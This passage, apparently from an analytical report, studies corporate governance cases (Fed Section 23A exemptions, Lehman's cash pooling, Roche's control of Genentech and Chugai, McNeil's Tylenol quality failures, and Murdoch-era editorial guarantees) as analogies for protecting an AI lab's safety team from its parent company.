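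Banks deal with their affiliates constantly, yet the Fed published fairly few exemptions, so Section 23A may still have prevented many bad transactions that left no trace. Omarova concedes that this argument has some force. The Fed did not normally publish refusals, and a bank that sensed reluctance would usually drop its request. But she suspects that some groups needed no exemption because they had found ways round the limits. Until 2010, for instance, the caps did not cover derivatives, which a bank could use to support an affiliate without lending to it.

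The Fed's two duties explain much of what happened. Section 23A made it responsible for keeping each bank separate from its group, but it was also responsible for the stability of the financial system. In ordinary times it could do both, but when they conflicted it put the system first, as most central bankers probably would. The parent companies could not waive the rule themselves, so they asked the Fed for relief at a time when it had its own strong reasons to grant it, as HSBC's regulator did over SVB UK in 2023. They did not have to defeat the Fed in court or hide anything from it.

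### Who must agree now

In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, ended the Fed's sole control over exemptions. The U.S. Code now also gives a role to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and has to pay when an insured bank fails.

The Comptroller issues the exemption for a national bank, but only after finding jointly with the Fed that it meets the old public-interest test. The two agencies must then notify the FDIC, which can block the exemption within sixty days by objecting that it poses an unacceptable risk to the insurance fund. The FDIC has the same power over general exemptions that the Fed makes by regulation. For a state-chartered bank, the Fed and the FDIC must both agree to the exemption, and the FDIC must find the risk to the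 fund acceptable. Dodd-Frank also applied the caps to derivatives, to the extent that they expose the bank to an affiliate's default. It required affiliates to keep their collateral at the full level throughout a loan, whereas previously they had to meet that level only on the day the bank made the loan.

The FDIC's veto improves the design because it gives a say to the body that would bear the loss. It may also slow exemptions down. JPMorgan received its Bear Stearns exemption sixteen days after agreeing to the takeover, well within the period the FDIC now has to object. Omarova is still sceptical. The FDIC concurred with most, if not all, of the earlier exemptions, although its agreement may have been a formality. The heads of all three agencies also sit on a council responsible for the stability of the whole system, so in another crisis they could all feel the pressure that the Fed felt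 in 2007. An outside veto is most useful if its holder is not under pressure from the same emergency that makes a waiver attractive.

### Lehman's missing cash in London

At Lehman Brothers, cash could leave a subsidiary without special permission. Its main European business, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), was a British company with its own directors, creditors and regulator. The group's New York parent routinely collected spare cash from the subsidiaries at the end of the day and sent back what they needed afterwards.

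Many companies pool their subsidiaries' cash because it can reduce the total they need to hold. If three subsidiaries each need $2 billion on a bad day, they must hold $6 billion between them to be safe separately. If their bad days rarely coincide, a shared pool of $3 billion may be enough. But each subsidiary exchanges money in its own account for a claim on its parent, which is as good as cash only while the parent can pay.

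On 15 September 2008 the parent filed for bankruptcy. The London company could not pay its debts that day without money from New York and entered administration, a British insolvency procedure. Newspapers soon reported that about $8 billion had moved from London to New York shortly before the collapse. That figure is only a rough guide to the loss, because companies across the group owed one another large sums in both directions.

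The London company's administrators, from the accounting firm PwC, had repaid its ordinary creditors in full by 2014, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled on how to distribute a surplus of several billion pounds. The money came from many assets and settlements, so full repayment does not mean that all the missing cash returned. Legal separateness helped the creditors because they had first call on the London company's assets and on whatever it could recover from the rest of the group. But it could not keep the business running in September 2008, when the company needed cash and its valid claim on New York could not provide it in time.

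## Genentech and Chugai under Roche

The Swiss drug company Roche has controlled two research-led companies for decades but fully owns only one of them. It took a majority stake in Genentech, a Californian biotechnology company, in 1990 and bought out the other shareholders in 2009. It took a majority stake in Chugai, a Japanese drug company, in 2002, but Chugai's remaining shares still trade on the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

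Roche said it would respect the independence of both companies' research. The promise concerned scientific autonomy rather than safety, and it gave nobody a new power to hold back a drug that might be dangerous. Roche also had a commercial reason to keep the promise, because independent scientists might find drugs that its own would miss. By contrast, a parent company that has to delay a product for safety often has a commercial reason to release it on schedule.

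### How Roche bought Genentech and sold part of it again

Genentech's board approved the original deal in February 1990, under which Roche would invest $492 million (Los Angeles Times, 1990). By September Roche owned 60% of the company. The public kept 40%, but Roche could make Genentech buy those shares back at any time until June 1995. The two companies then extended this option to June 1999, at a price that rose every quarter to a maximum of $82 a share, according to BioWorld. If Roche let the option lapse, shareholders could sell at $60. In the same negotiation, Roche gained the right to license Genentech's new products outside the United States.

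Roche used its option in June 1999, and Genentech redeemed the public's shares for about $3.8 billion. According to Genentech's *Schedule 14D-9* (2009), a filing from the later takeover battle, Roche was then the sole owner for about a month, during which it rewrote Genentech's charter and bylaws and had the company sign new contracts. Between July 1999 and March 2000, Roche sold about 42% of the shares back to the public for roughly $9.3 billion.

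Roche therefore set the rules while Genentech had no outside shareholders. As in the Anadarko case, the directors had only the parent's interests to consider. Investors who bought shares later could read the terms and decide what to pay, but they had no part in negotiating them.

### The affiliation agreement

The main contract was Genentech and Roche's *Affiliation Agreement* (1999), which worked alongside the new bylaws. The bylaws required at least three directors chosen by Roche, one Genentech executive and at least three independent directors. An independent director could not work for Roche or for any business that depended on Roche for more than 10% of its revenue or earnings. In 2008 the board had seven members, only three of them from Roche.

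Roche could change that at any time. It was entitled, on request, to board seats in proportion to its shareholding, rounded up as long as it owned more than half the company. Its 55.9% stake equated to 3.9 of the seven seats, which rounded up to four, a majority. Until the new directors took their seats, the board needed Roche's consent for anything outside ordinary business. Roche also held two of the three places on the committee that nominated the other directors, so every independent nominee needed the support of at least one Roche representative.

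Roche's directors had to approve any purchase or sale of a substantial part of Genentech's business, normally 10% or more, and most large share issues. Genentech had to negotiate with Roche for three to six months before signing a major licensing or marketing deal with anyone else. A separate contract gave Roche an option on Genentech's products outside the United States until 2015.

Genentech's minority shareholders could insist on a fair price in a merger with Roche, but they could not refuse to sell. Roche could merge Genentech into itself if most of the votes cast by other shareholders were in favour, with no single holder casting more than 5% of the total. If Roche lost that vote, it could still complete the merger by paying at least the average of the midpoints of two valuations, made by investment banks that a committee of independent directors would choose. For example, if one bank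 valued the shares at $90 to $110 and the other at $100 to $130, the midpoints would be $100 and $115, and Roche would have to pay at least $107.50 per share.

Genentech's summary of the agreement mentions no protection for its research budget or its choice of projects. Its scientific independence depended on Roche's habit of leaving it alone. According to the filing, no Roche employee took part in day-to-day management after 1990, and Roche's role was limited to its board seats. Genentech was resisting a takeover when it wrote this and had reason to stress its independence, but Roche does seem to have largely let it run itself for eighteen years.

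### The takeover of 2008–2009

Relations worsened after Roche asked to change a rule protecting its stake in Genentech. Genentech had to buy back enough of its own shares to stop new issues, such as those to employees, from diluting Roche's stake below a fixed minimum. In late 2007 Roche's chairman, Franz Humer, told Genentech's chief executive, Arthur Levinson, that Roche wanted to buy more shares and have the minimum rise with each purchase. Roche offered nothing in return. The independent directors took advice, concluded that the change was valuable, and in April 2008 declined to approve it on those terms. A Roche representative then warned Genentech's management of "consequences". By mid-May, Roche was working with its advisers on a full takeover.

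On 20 July 2008 Roche offered $89 a share, or about $43.7 billion, for the 44.1% of Genentech that it did not own. It expected the merger to save $750 million to $850 million a year before tax. Genentech's board referred the offer to a special committee of its three independent directors, Charles Sanders, Herbert Boyer and Debra Reed, and promised not to approve a deal unless the committee recommended it.

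The committee hired its own bankers and lawyers, had management prepare a new financial forecast, and decided unanimously in August that the offer substantially undervalued Genentech. Sanders told Humer that the committee was content to keep the existing ownership, but Humer replied that this was not acceptable to Roche. In October he said that if the committee asked for more than $100 a share, Roche would bypass it with a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from their holders. In December the committee proposed $112 a share as a starting point for negotiation.

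Share prices had fallen heavily by then, and the delay was helping Roche. On 30 January 2009 it withdrew the $89 proposal and announced a tender offer at $86.50, which the Genentech committee called "unilateral and opportunistic". The offer was due to close on 12 March, about a month before Genentech expected the results of an important trial of its cancer drug Avastin. Shareholders would have to decide whether to sell before they knew if the results would make the company more valuable, and the committee told them not to sell.

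Roche raised its offer to $93 a share on 6 March. Two days later Sanders asked for a price in the high nineties, and he and Humer settled on $95. According to Genentech's *Amendment No. 5 to Schedule 14D-9* (2009), the committee accepted because enough shareholders might have sold at $93 for the tender offer to succeed without the committee's support. The remaining shareholders would then have owned part of a company that Roche controlled even more tightly, with no assurance that Roche would ever buy them out. The two companies signed a merger agreement on 12 March. Roche and Genentech put the total payment at about $46.8 billion.

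The committee thus obtained $3.1 billion more than Roche had first proposed and raised the price almost 10% above the January offer. It could do this because it had reliable information and its recommendation influenced the other shareholders. Roche also owed those shareholders a duty of loyalty.

None of this let the committee keep Genentech separate. Its job was to represent the public shareholders, who could sell to Roche whatever the committee advised, and Roche could take over the board even if they did not sell. Genentech's leaders also had a financial interest in the outcome. At $95 a share, the directors and executive officers held shares and options worth about $1 billion, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. The committee approved payments to encourage executives to stay through a merger, and severance pay for those who left because their authority had been materially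 reduced. These payments gave executives some personal protection but did not stop Roche from reducing their authority.

### What happened to the research promise

In its first announcement, Roche said that Genentech's South San Francisco site would operate as "an independent research and early development center", Ophthalmology Times reported. Humer told Sanders in September 2008 that setting up a governance system would be critical to preserving the researchers' autonomy and culture, and Roche repeated in the merger announcement that Genentech's culture would survive. After the purchase, Genentech had no outside shareholders to object if Roche changed its mind.

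The research unit, Genentech Research and Early Development (gRED), still exists, and some prominent scientists stayed for many years. Ira Mellman, who joined in 2007 and ran cancer immunology for twelve years, left in 2024, and the biochemist Vishva Dixit, who joined in 1997, left in 2026. In 2024 Fierce Biotech's *Genentech to shut down cancer immunology research department amid broader R&D rethink* still described Genentech as one of the main engines of drug research for its parent. This suggests that Roche did not destroy Genentech's research soon after buying it.

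The later record is more troubled. Mellman left as Genentech merged cancer immunology with molecular oncology and moved some other research teams, according to BioCentury's *Mellman leaving gRED as part of oncology restructuring* (2024). Three vice presidents, Dixit, Man-Wah Tan and Todd McDevitt, lost their jobs when gRED restructured again in June 2026. The company would not say how many other people were affected, Dunleavy (2026) reported in *Genentech executes another round of layoffs, with 3 VPs axed*. A month later Genentech disclosed 103 layoffs, according to Fierce Biotech's *Genentech lays off 103 alongside gRED rethink, pens $490M breast cancer collab* (2026).

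Genentech also announced 436 job cuts in April 2024, about 3% of its staff. It cut at least 489 more jobs in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Roche's Genentech cut at least 489 jobs last year, new disclosure reveals* (2026). These cuts total at least 925 jobs across the whole company, not only among its researchers.

Aviv Regev, the head of gRED, told journalists that Genentech had combined the cancer departments for "scientific reasons" (Fierce Biotech, *Genentech's cancer restructure was made 'for scientific reasons'*). In 2026 Genentech said its changes would direct resources to the work with the greatest impact for patients (BioSpace, *Genentech R&D layoffs hit top exec*), and a spokesperson called most of the changes "focused adjustments within Genentech".

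Outsiders have been harsher. The biotechnology investor Brad Loncar wrote in 2024 that Genentech's decline "over the last 10+ years has been sad to watch". Oncology Pipeline's *Just how independent is Genentech?* argued that Roche's claim to run it autonomously had seemed unconvincing since 2009, and cited the exits of several important executives. Those exits are weak evidence of lost autonomy without the executives' accounts of why they left. People also leave for better jobs or because a project failed, and the article notes that Roche had suffered prominent clinical trial setbacks.

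Both accounts could be partly true. A research head may have good scientific reasons for merging two departments and still work within a budget the parent set. Roche kept its promise in the narrow sense that gRED remains a distinct unit with its own head, but nobody outside the group can tell how free that head is to refuse a cut.

### Chugai's alliance

Chugai was still independent when it agreed terms with Roche. In October 2002 it merged with Roche's Japanese business, and Roche acquired a majority of the combined company. Chugai kept its name and chief executive. Roche's stake could not exceed 50.1% for the first five years or 59.9% for the next five, according to Chugai's *Strategic Alliance with Roche*. There has been no fixed cap since October 2012, but Roche must cooperate in keeping Chugai listed in Tokyo, which requires other investors to hold some of the shares.

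Roche now holds 59.89% of Chugai, according to Chugai's *Basic Approach*, but the alliance lets it nominate fewer than half of the directors. The nine-member board has three Chugai executives, three people from Roche and three independent directors. Roche must keep at least 25% of the shares and cannot sell any to a competitor unless Chugai's board approves. Chugai also stays out of the Roche group's cash management system, so it avoids the arrangement that left Lehman's London subsidiary without money in 2008.

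The commercial terms tie the companies closely together. Chugai has first refusal on Roche's drugs in Japan, and Roche has first refusal on Chugai's drugs everywhere except Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chugai's discoveries do not all go to its parent. It has licensed one obesity drug, emugrobart, to Roche and another, orforglipron, to Roche's American rival Eli Lilly. But because Roche has first refusal, it probably turned orforglipron down before Lilly licensed it.

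The main protections have held for 24 years, but revisions to the agreement have strengthened Roche's position. In 2014 Roche obtained first refusal on all of Chugai's products, according to Pharma Japan's *Roche Obtains First Refusal Right for All Chugai's Products* (2014). After the Tokyo exchange reorganised its markets in April 2022, the companies updated the listing promise and changed Roche's right to buy new shares. Roche could previously use that right to keep its stake at 50.1%, but it can now preserve whatever stake it has, as Chugai's *Partial Revision of the Basic Alliance Agreement with Roche* explains. The revised right resembles the protection against dilution that Genentech's independent directors refused to give away in 2008, although Roche must pay the same price as any other buyer.

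Chugai set up a permanent special committee in March 2022 to review dealings in which Roche's interests might conflict with those of minority shareholders. In 2025 the committee met three times, for a total of 95 minutes, and found no transaction that harmed minority shareholders. The first meeting lasted five minutes and dealt only with who would chair the committee. The reviews may have been brief because there was little to dispute, but they are not strong evidence of close scrutiny. In Chugai's *Independent Outside Directors' Perspectives*, one independent director praised the Roche directors' respect for Chugai's autonomy. This is useful first-hand testimony, although a sitting director is unlikely to criticise the parent in a company publication.

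### Why Roche treated them differently

One explanation is the contracts. Chugai's founding family and managers could refuse to sell in 2002, and The Shashi's *Handing Roche a majority of the equity (2002)*, a Japanese account of the deal, says they made keeping the company's listing, name and management a condition of it. Genentech's public investors bought their shares after Roche had set the terms. Genentech's agreement set out how Roche was to carry out a merger, whereas Chugai's requires Roche to help keep the company listed.

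Roche also had more to gain from buying all of Genentech than all of Chugai. It expected large savings from combining its operations with Genentech's, and its option on Genentech's new products outside the United States was due to expire in 2015. The special committee's bankers pointed out that Genentech could charge market rates for those rights after that. Roche had already merged its Japanese business into Chugai in 2002, so there was probably less duplication to remove there.

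Chugai says that its autonomy brings a diversity of research that benefits the whole group. This may well be why Roche is content with the alliance, but it does not explain why Roche treated Chugai and Genentech differently, because Roche praised Genentech's independent research in much the same terms while it was buying the company. Roche also wanted to buy out the minority shareholders of another subsidiary, Foundation Medicine. In 2018 it made a tender offer for all the shares of the American company, where it already had directors on the board (Roche, 2018).

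The contract and the economics both favoured Chugai's independence, so we cannot tell from its survival which mattered more. The contract would face a real test if Roche decided it could earn considerably more by owning all of Chugai.

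## Drug quality control at Johnson & Johnson's McNeil

Roche promised to leave its subsidiaries' scientists alone, but the promise gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous product. American drug law requires every drug maker to give one group of employees that power. McNeil Consumer Healthcare, which made Tylenol and had belonged to Johnson & Johnson (J&J) since 1959, had such a group. But between 2008 and 2010 McNeil was repeatedly slow to investigate faults, and it eventually recalled more than 136 million bottles of children's medicine. Of the cases outside AI, this one comes closest to a safety team inside a lab that a larger company owns.

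### The power to reject a batch

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires a drug maker to have a unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records to make sure any errors were fully investigated, and it approves the specifications and procedures that affect a drug's quality. It must have adequate laboratories and written duties. The company cannot lawfully ship a batch the unit has rejected, even if the plant manager wants to.

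Neither McNeil nor J&J could change this rule, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, enforces it by inspecting factories. But the company appoints and pays the unit's staff. The rule sets no budget for the unit and does not specify who should choose its head or whom the head should report to. A neighbouring rule requires enough qualified staff for the work, but in practice the company decides how many are enough until an inspector disagrees.

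The European Union makes a named individual responsible for certifying each batch of a drug. Under a 2001 directive, a drug maker must always have at least one Qualified Person, who needs a degree in pharmacy or a related science and practical experience of testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, this person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the drug's licence. Member states can allow the suspension of a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

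Requiring a personal signature makes it less likely that each department will leave responsibility to another, and people whose careers depend on their signatures have good reason to withhold them when in doubt. But the company still chooses the Qualified Person and can look for a more obliging one.

### The musty smell

In June 2006 J&J announced that it was buying Pfizer's consumer health business, according to a later FDA inspection report. It then had to combine that business with its own. In the spring of 2008, customers began to complain that Tylenol from McNeil's plant in Las Piedras, Puerto Rico, had a musty smell. Some reported nausea, stomach pain or vomiting.

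The FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2010), which inspectors handed to the plant on 8 January 2010, reports that McNeil's staff had confirmed the smell by September 2008. They looked for micro-organisms, found none, and did not test for chemical contamination. Somebody started a form to notify management but did not complete it, and it never went to the site's head of quality for approval. McNeil opened a formal investigation a year later, on 17 September 2009. McNeil received more than 200 complaints about one product, Tylenol Arthritis Relief.

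The smell came from a chemical that had got into the packaging from treated wooden pallets. J&J's chief executive, William Weldon, said that the cause was very hard to identify but conceded that McNeil should have identified it in 2008. He was testifying at a September 2010 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, published as *Johnson & Johnson's Recall of Children's Tylenol and Other Children's Medicines* (2011).

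The inspectors found a similar lack of curiosity about mix-ups, in which pills of one medicine turn up among those of another. McNeil had received 123 complaints about mix-ups since August 2008. Its quality unit confirmed none of them and classed them all as isolated occurrences, although the plant had reported twelve mix-ups over the same period. This happened without anyone having to overrule the unit, which had the authority to look for a pattern but did not use it.

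### The covert purchase of Motrin

On 16 April 2008, two electrical failures and a broken bag interrupted the drying of material for Motrin, a painkiller. The operator noted this in the production record, but nobody investigated. In November a laboratory test found that caplets made from the material dissolved too slowly. McNeil never established whether the interruption caused this.

McNeil did tell the FDA about the test that month. In March 2009 it added that it expected to find none of the affected packs still in shops and had hired a contractor to check. But on 1 April it instructed the contractor's staff to buy every affected pack they found, behave like ordinary customers and tell the shops nothing about the product. After 250 visits they had found 264 packs. A rough projection in an internal email was that 5,280 might remain across 5,000 shops, or 6.3% of everything shipped, but five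 days later, in its next report to the FDA, McNeil put the figure at about 1%. It disclosed in the report that it was removing the packs, but not that it had told the contractor's staff to pose as customers.

Congress later obtained emails in which McNeil's managers discussed the plan. In one, a manager called avoiding a formal recall "a major win for us, as it limits the press" and put the cost at about $400,000, roughly twice the original quote. McNeil's president, Peter Luther, replied that he hoped they would not really double their costs, and told the group to get it done as soon as possible. In July the FDA told McNeil to register the operation as a recall, and McNeil did so in early August.

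Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's deputy commissioner, admitted to the committee that the agency could have moved faster. One McNeil employee had written that the agency was "really bending the rules" for the company. Sharfstein said he had seen no evidence that the FDA knew the buyers were posing as customers. He also pointed out that the FDA had no legal power to order a drug recall, and he believed it would have prevented the whole episode if it had had that power.

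J&J said the slow caplets were not a safety hazard, and the committee's senior Republican accepted that the worst likely result was a headache that did not go away. The limit the case shows on a quality unit's authority is more worrying. McNeil's laboratory did its job and found the fault, but the caplets were already in shops. The federal rule lets the unit reject a drug but gives it no control over a recall, so managers concerned about cost and press coverage decided how to get the caplets back. A safety team that can block the release of an AI model would have the same problem if it discovered a fault after release.

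### The children's medicines

McNeil made its liquid medicines for children at Fort Washington, Pennsylvania. Sharfstein described the plant's problems at an earlier hearing in May 2010, which the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2011) also published. McNeil's own standard barred it from using an ingredient if any part of the supplier's master lot contained a certain type of bacteria. The supplier had found such bacteria in some parts of one lot, but McNeil used other parts that had not tested positive. The FDA judged the risk to the public remote because the finished medicine had tested negative. McNeil still recalled almost eight million bottles in 2009 because it had broken its own rule.

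Some bottles also contained metal. On 1 May 2009 a customer complained of black specks in Infants' Tylenol, and the specks contained nickel and chromium. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McNeil-PPC Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the FDA later asked McNeil to list the batches in which it had found particles since the previous year's inspection. McNeil listed 30 and had no plan for correcting the problem.

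By then the FDA had lost patience. It sent McNeil a public warning letter on 15 January 2010, and on 19 February it summoned senior J&J officials to a meeting, deliberately bypassing McNeil's managers. Sharfstein called this an extraordinary step. Inspectors returned to Fort Washington in April, a few days after McNeil had stopped production because of the particles. On 30 April McNeil announced the recall of more than 136 million bottles. The FDA again thought the risk remote. It later examined over 2,400 reports of ill effects and found no direct link between the recalled products and any serious illness or death.

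Weldon told Congress in September that J&J was investing more than $100 million in McNeil's plants and other improvements. McNeil had new heads of quality and manufacturing, though Luther remained its president. One executive now oversaw quality and manufacturing across J&J's companies and reported directly to Weldon, and quality staff could ask them both for money. Even so, an inspection of Fort Washington that ended in December 2010 found continuing faults in how the plant handled complaints and carried out investigations, according to PharmTech's *FDA Cites Problems at J&J's Fort Washington Plant*.

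In March 2011 McNeil agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree barred McNeil from making drugs at its Fort Washington plant until the FDA was satisfied that the plant complied with the law, PharmTech (2011) reported. Outside experts had to inspect Fort Washington, Las Piedras and a third plant in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and McNeil faced fines of up to $10 million a year if it broke the decree, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA cracks down on J&J sites linked to recalls* (2011).

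The criminal case ended in March 2015, when McNeil pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, delivering adulterated medicines for sale. It paid a $20 million fine and forfeited $5 million. McNeil Consumer Healthcare (2015) described the offence as "the inadequate filing of required documents" and announced that an outside expert had certified all three plants. The Washington Informer's *Maker of Kids' Tylenol Pleads Guilty Over Metal Particles* reports that prosecutors said McNeil had known about the metal for nearly a year without taking immediate steps to fix it, and that both sides told the court nobody had been injured. American law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker breaks the manufacturing rules, so prosecutors did not have to prove that any particular bottle was faulty.

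The $25 million penalty was less than 2% of J&J's lost sales, which CBS News' *How J&J Misled the FDA Over Its "Phantom Recall" of Motrin* put at more than $1.4 billion. The risk of losing sales therefore gave J&J a much stronger commercial reason to maintain good quality control at McNeil than the penalty did, but that did not prevent the failure.

### How far the parent was to blame

The hearings uncovered no order from J&J to release a faulty batch, and the emails about Motrin show that McNeil's president approved the covert purchases. Colleen Goggins, who ran J&J's consumer business and sat on its executive committee (Goggins, 2010), testified that she had not known about the purchases at the time. One congressman found this hard to believe because she had been closely involved in the recall of children's Tylenol.

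The case against J&J rests mainly on how it managed McNeil after the Pfizer purchase. Part of that case comes from a special committee of J&J's own board, which reported in June 2011 after shareholders demanded that the company sue those responsible for the recalls. The committee blamed poor management, staffing cuts and breakdowns in integrating the Pfizer business, according to BioSpace's *Johnson & Johnson Blames Staff Cuts, Pfizer Deal for Tylenol Recall Flood*. It also described "an adversarial relationship" between some quality-control and production staff, and an emphasis on production volume over compliance.

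The committee cleared J&J's top executives and advised against suing anyone. It accepted that the Motrin purchases were made without J&J's knowledge, a conclusion CBS News called a "whitewash". Its members were directors deciding whether their company should sue their colleagues, so their decision to clear the executives should be treated with some caution. Their admissions about staffing and integration are more credible because J&J had nothing to gain from them.

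Weldon, however, had told Congress that spending on quality at McNeil rose between 2006 and 2009, that the number of quality staff stayed constant, and that cost-cutting had not contributed to the problems. The two accounts may be compatible. The cuts could have fallen on other departments, or the same number of quality staff may have had more products to look after once the Pfizer brands arrived. According to a congressman's summary at the hearing, an August 2010 article in Fortune said the decline began in 2002, the year Weldon became chief executive. That was a journalist's inference, and Weldon rejected it.

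The claim that J&J shrank the quality unit's own budget is therefore unproven. There is better evidence, from both the special committee and the inspection records, that the unit had lost standing inside McNeil. There is also good evidence that J&J was slow to act once it knew of the trouble. The FDA wrote in its January 2010 warning letter that J&J had learned of the agency's concerns about the investigation and the recall but "did not take appropriate actions to resolve these issues" (quoted in Fierce Pharma's *FDA cites botches in Tylenol odor probe*).

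McNeil's quality unit kept its full legal power to reject drugs throughout. A parent company can weaken such a unit while leaving that power intact, by giving it more work than its staff can handle or by rewarding the managers who ship the most. It can also change whom a safety team reports to, as Google did when it moved its AI responsibility team. At McNeil, the people best placed to object to these kinds of changes worked for the company.

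The FDA's inspectors did not answer to Johnson & Johnson. They could read McNeil's complaint files and production records, and the agency could ask a court to keep a factory closed. But between inspections, they depended on McNeil to tell them about problems. McNeil was legally required to report a significant change in a drug already on sale within three working days, but its first report about the musty smell reached the FDA about sixteen months after the complaints began.

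## Editorial guarantees at The Times, The Wall Street Journal and CBS News

McNeil's quality staff could reject a drug, but nobody outside the company protected their jobs. Newspapers have tried to give their editors that protection. When Rupert Murdoch's companies bought The Times of London in 1981 and The Wall Street Journal in 2007, he had to agree each time not to dismiss the editor without the consent of a group of outsiders. CBS News, the news division of an American broadcaster, got a new owner in 2025. That owner also made formal promises about journalism, but it gave no outsider a say over who ran the newsroom.

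An editor is in a similar position to the head of safety at an AI lab. Doing either job well can lose the owner money or political allies, and the owner can usually find someone more agreeable.

### The Times and its national directors

Murdoch already owned two popular British newspapers, so he needed the government's consent to buy The Times and The Sunday Times. The minister could have asked the competition authority for a report first, but he decided against it because both papers were in financial trouble, according to the British culture ministry's later *Consultation on minded to decision by the Secretary of State*. Instead, he attached conditions to the sale.

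Murdoch's company had to keep the two papers separate, each with its own editor. It also had to rewrite the articles of association of the papers' holding company to give powers to six independent national directors. A majority of the directors had to approve the appointment or dismissal of either editor, and the directors would settle any dispute between an editor and the proprietor. The editors controlled the papers' political opinions and hired, fired and instructed the journalists. The company could not drop these conditions without the government's agreement.

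Murdoch's first choice as editor of The Times was Harold Evans, who had run The Sunday Times for fourteen years. They fell out, and in March 1982 Murdoch asked Evans to resign. Evans refused for about a week, then agreed terms and left, about a year after taking the job. Because he resigned, the national directors did not get to vote on whether to dismiss him.

Evans later accused Murdoch of breaking the guarantees by pressing him over the paper's politics. Murdoch told a public inquiry in 2012 that Evans had faced a revolt by his own staff, and denied telling him what line to take. The accounts conflict on the motive, but in both of them the directors' veto did not decide the outcome. In 2007, Murdoch offered a similar arrangement to the owners of The Wall Street Journal. International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* reported that Evans and others said at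 the time that the original had failed to stop Murdoch from influencing The Times.

### Release from the undertakings

The conditions remained in force for decades, until the government replaced them in July 2019 with undertakings that let the two papers share journalists. It also tightened the rules on the national directors because, according to DCMS (2019), the 1981 arrangements had "lacked clarity and certainty over roles and responsibilities". Less than two years later, Murdoch's British company, News UK, asked the government to release it from the undertakings altogether.

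News UK argued that readers had moved online, that the pandemic had made matters worse, and that no competitor had to bear similar costs. It said it had a commercial reason not to interfere with its editors, because the papers sold partly on their reputation for independence. It also offered to write similar protections into the editors' contracts.

The competition authority agreed that releasing the company from its obligations would help its finances considerably, but nearly all of that benefit would come from merging the two papers' operations. The independence obligations, including the national directors, accounted for only a small part of the papers' costs, so the financial case for removing the directors was weak.

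The media regulator, Ofcom, acknowledged that release would give the proprietor an opportunity to exert more influence. It still concluded that this was unlikely to harm the public interest, because readers had many other sources of news and the company had commercial reasons to keep the papers accurate. It called News UK's replacement measures a good signal of intent but said they gave no firm guarantee of free expression in the long term.

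Hardly anyone objected, and the first public consultation drew only four responses. The national directors told the ministry that the undertakings were no longer relevant. The editors, John Witherow and Emma Tucker, also wrote in support, saying that the promised contract terms reassured them, Press Gazette reported. They may well have been sincere, although an editor has little to gain by telling the government that the owner needs oversight.

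In February 2022, the government announced its final decision in UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022). The six directors left soon after. According to Press Gazette, News UK proposed a committee of at least three independent members to monitor and mediate disputes. The new safeguards are weaker because they depend on the company's own promises. An editor can enforce a contract but can also give up its protection in exchange for a payment on leaving.

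### The Dow Jones agreement

The Bancroft family had controlled Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, for about a century when Murdoch's News Corporation offered $5 billion for it in 2007. The family would support the sale only with a contract protecting the paper's editors. The version attached to the merger documents, News Corporation's *Agreement*, is much more detailed than the British conditions of 1981.

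The Wall Street Journal agreement set up a special committee of five "distinguished community or journalistic leaders" with no ties to the company, the Murdochs or the Bancrofts. The members choose their own successors. The company may object to a candidate only if its objection is reasonable and made within ten business days. Only the other members can remove a member, and disagreement over a decision is not a valid reason.

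The committee must approve the appointment and removal of the Journal's managing editor, who runs the news pages, and its editorial page editor. It has the same power over the managing editor of the company's newswires, unless that person reports to the Journal's managing editor. The company also needs the committee's consent for a large pay cut, a relocation or a material change of duties that could amount to forcing an editor out without dismissing them.

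An editor can take a dispute with the owner to the committee, whose decision is binding. The committee can see the company's records, hire lawyers and investigators at the company's expense, and publish its findings in the Journal. If the company breaks the agreement, the committee can claim damages and ask a court to order compliance. The company initially paid each member $100,000 a year. Changing the committee's powers requires the agreement of the company and four of the committee's five members. Anyone who buys the Journal must also take on the agreement.

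The agreement is strong on appointment, enforcement and amendment, but it leaves the owner in control of the money. Editors decide how to spend their budgets, but the company sets those budgets and its decision is final. The committee is the only outside body that can sue to enforce the agreement, since journalists, readers and the Bancrofts have no right to enforce it.

### How Marcus Brauchli left

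News Corporation completed the purchase in December 2007 and kept the Journal's managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, in his job, as the agreement required. At the committee's regular meeting in February 2008, Brauchli reported no problems. In early April, two of Murdoch's senior executives, Robert Thomson and Les Hinton, told him they would prefer to choose their own editor, according to a magazine report quoted by Talking Biz News (2008). On 21 April, Murdoch telephoned the committee's members to say Brauchli was resigning, and the company announced the resignation the next day.

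The committee published a chronology of these events a week later. It said that learning of the matter afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". But CJR, a magazine that covers the press, reported in *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) that the committee's members had decided there was no practical way to "unresign" Brauchli and start again.

The owner's side relied on the text of the agreement, which gave the committee power over appointments and dismissals. The committee did not have to approve Brauchli's exit, according to the Journal's own report, quoted by Press Gazette. Brauchli also said he had not thought the agreement required him to report a voluntary resignation, though he regretted that the committee had learned of it so late. By then he had accepted a role advising News Corporation, which included looking at a possible business channel in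 Asia, according to Talking Biz News.

Whether the resignation was voluntary is debatable. If the executives had cut Brauchli's pay or taken away his duties, they would clearly have needed the committee's consent. Telling him that they wanted somebody else had much the same effect, but he was the person best placed to complain, and he did not. A court might have found that he was forced out, but the committee would have had to sue News Corporation while Brauchli himself maintained that he had chosen to go.

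The company still needed the committee's approval for a successor, and News Corporation proposed Thomson. The committee called the process by which he and Hinton had removed Brauchli "unacceptable", but it found that editorial integrity had not been at issue and called Thomson an "excellent choice", WARC reported. Hinton apologised. Murdoch already had the editor he wanted by the time the committee obtained amendments that closed much of the gap. Under these amendments, described by Talking Biz News, the company must give timely notice of possible changes and get approval before taking steps that might lead to an editor's removal.

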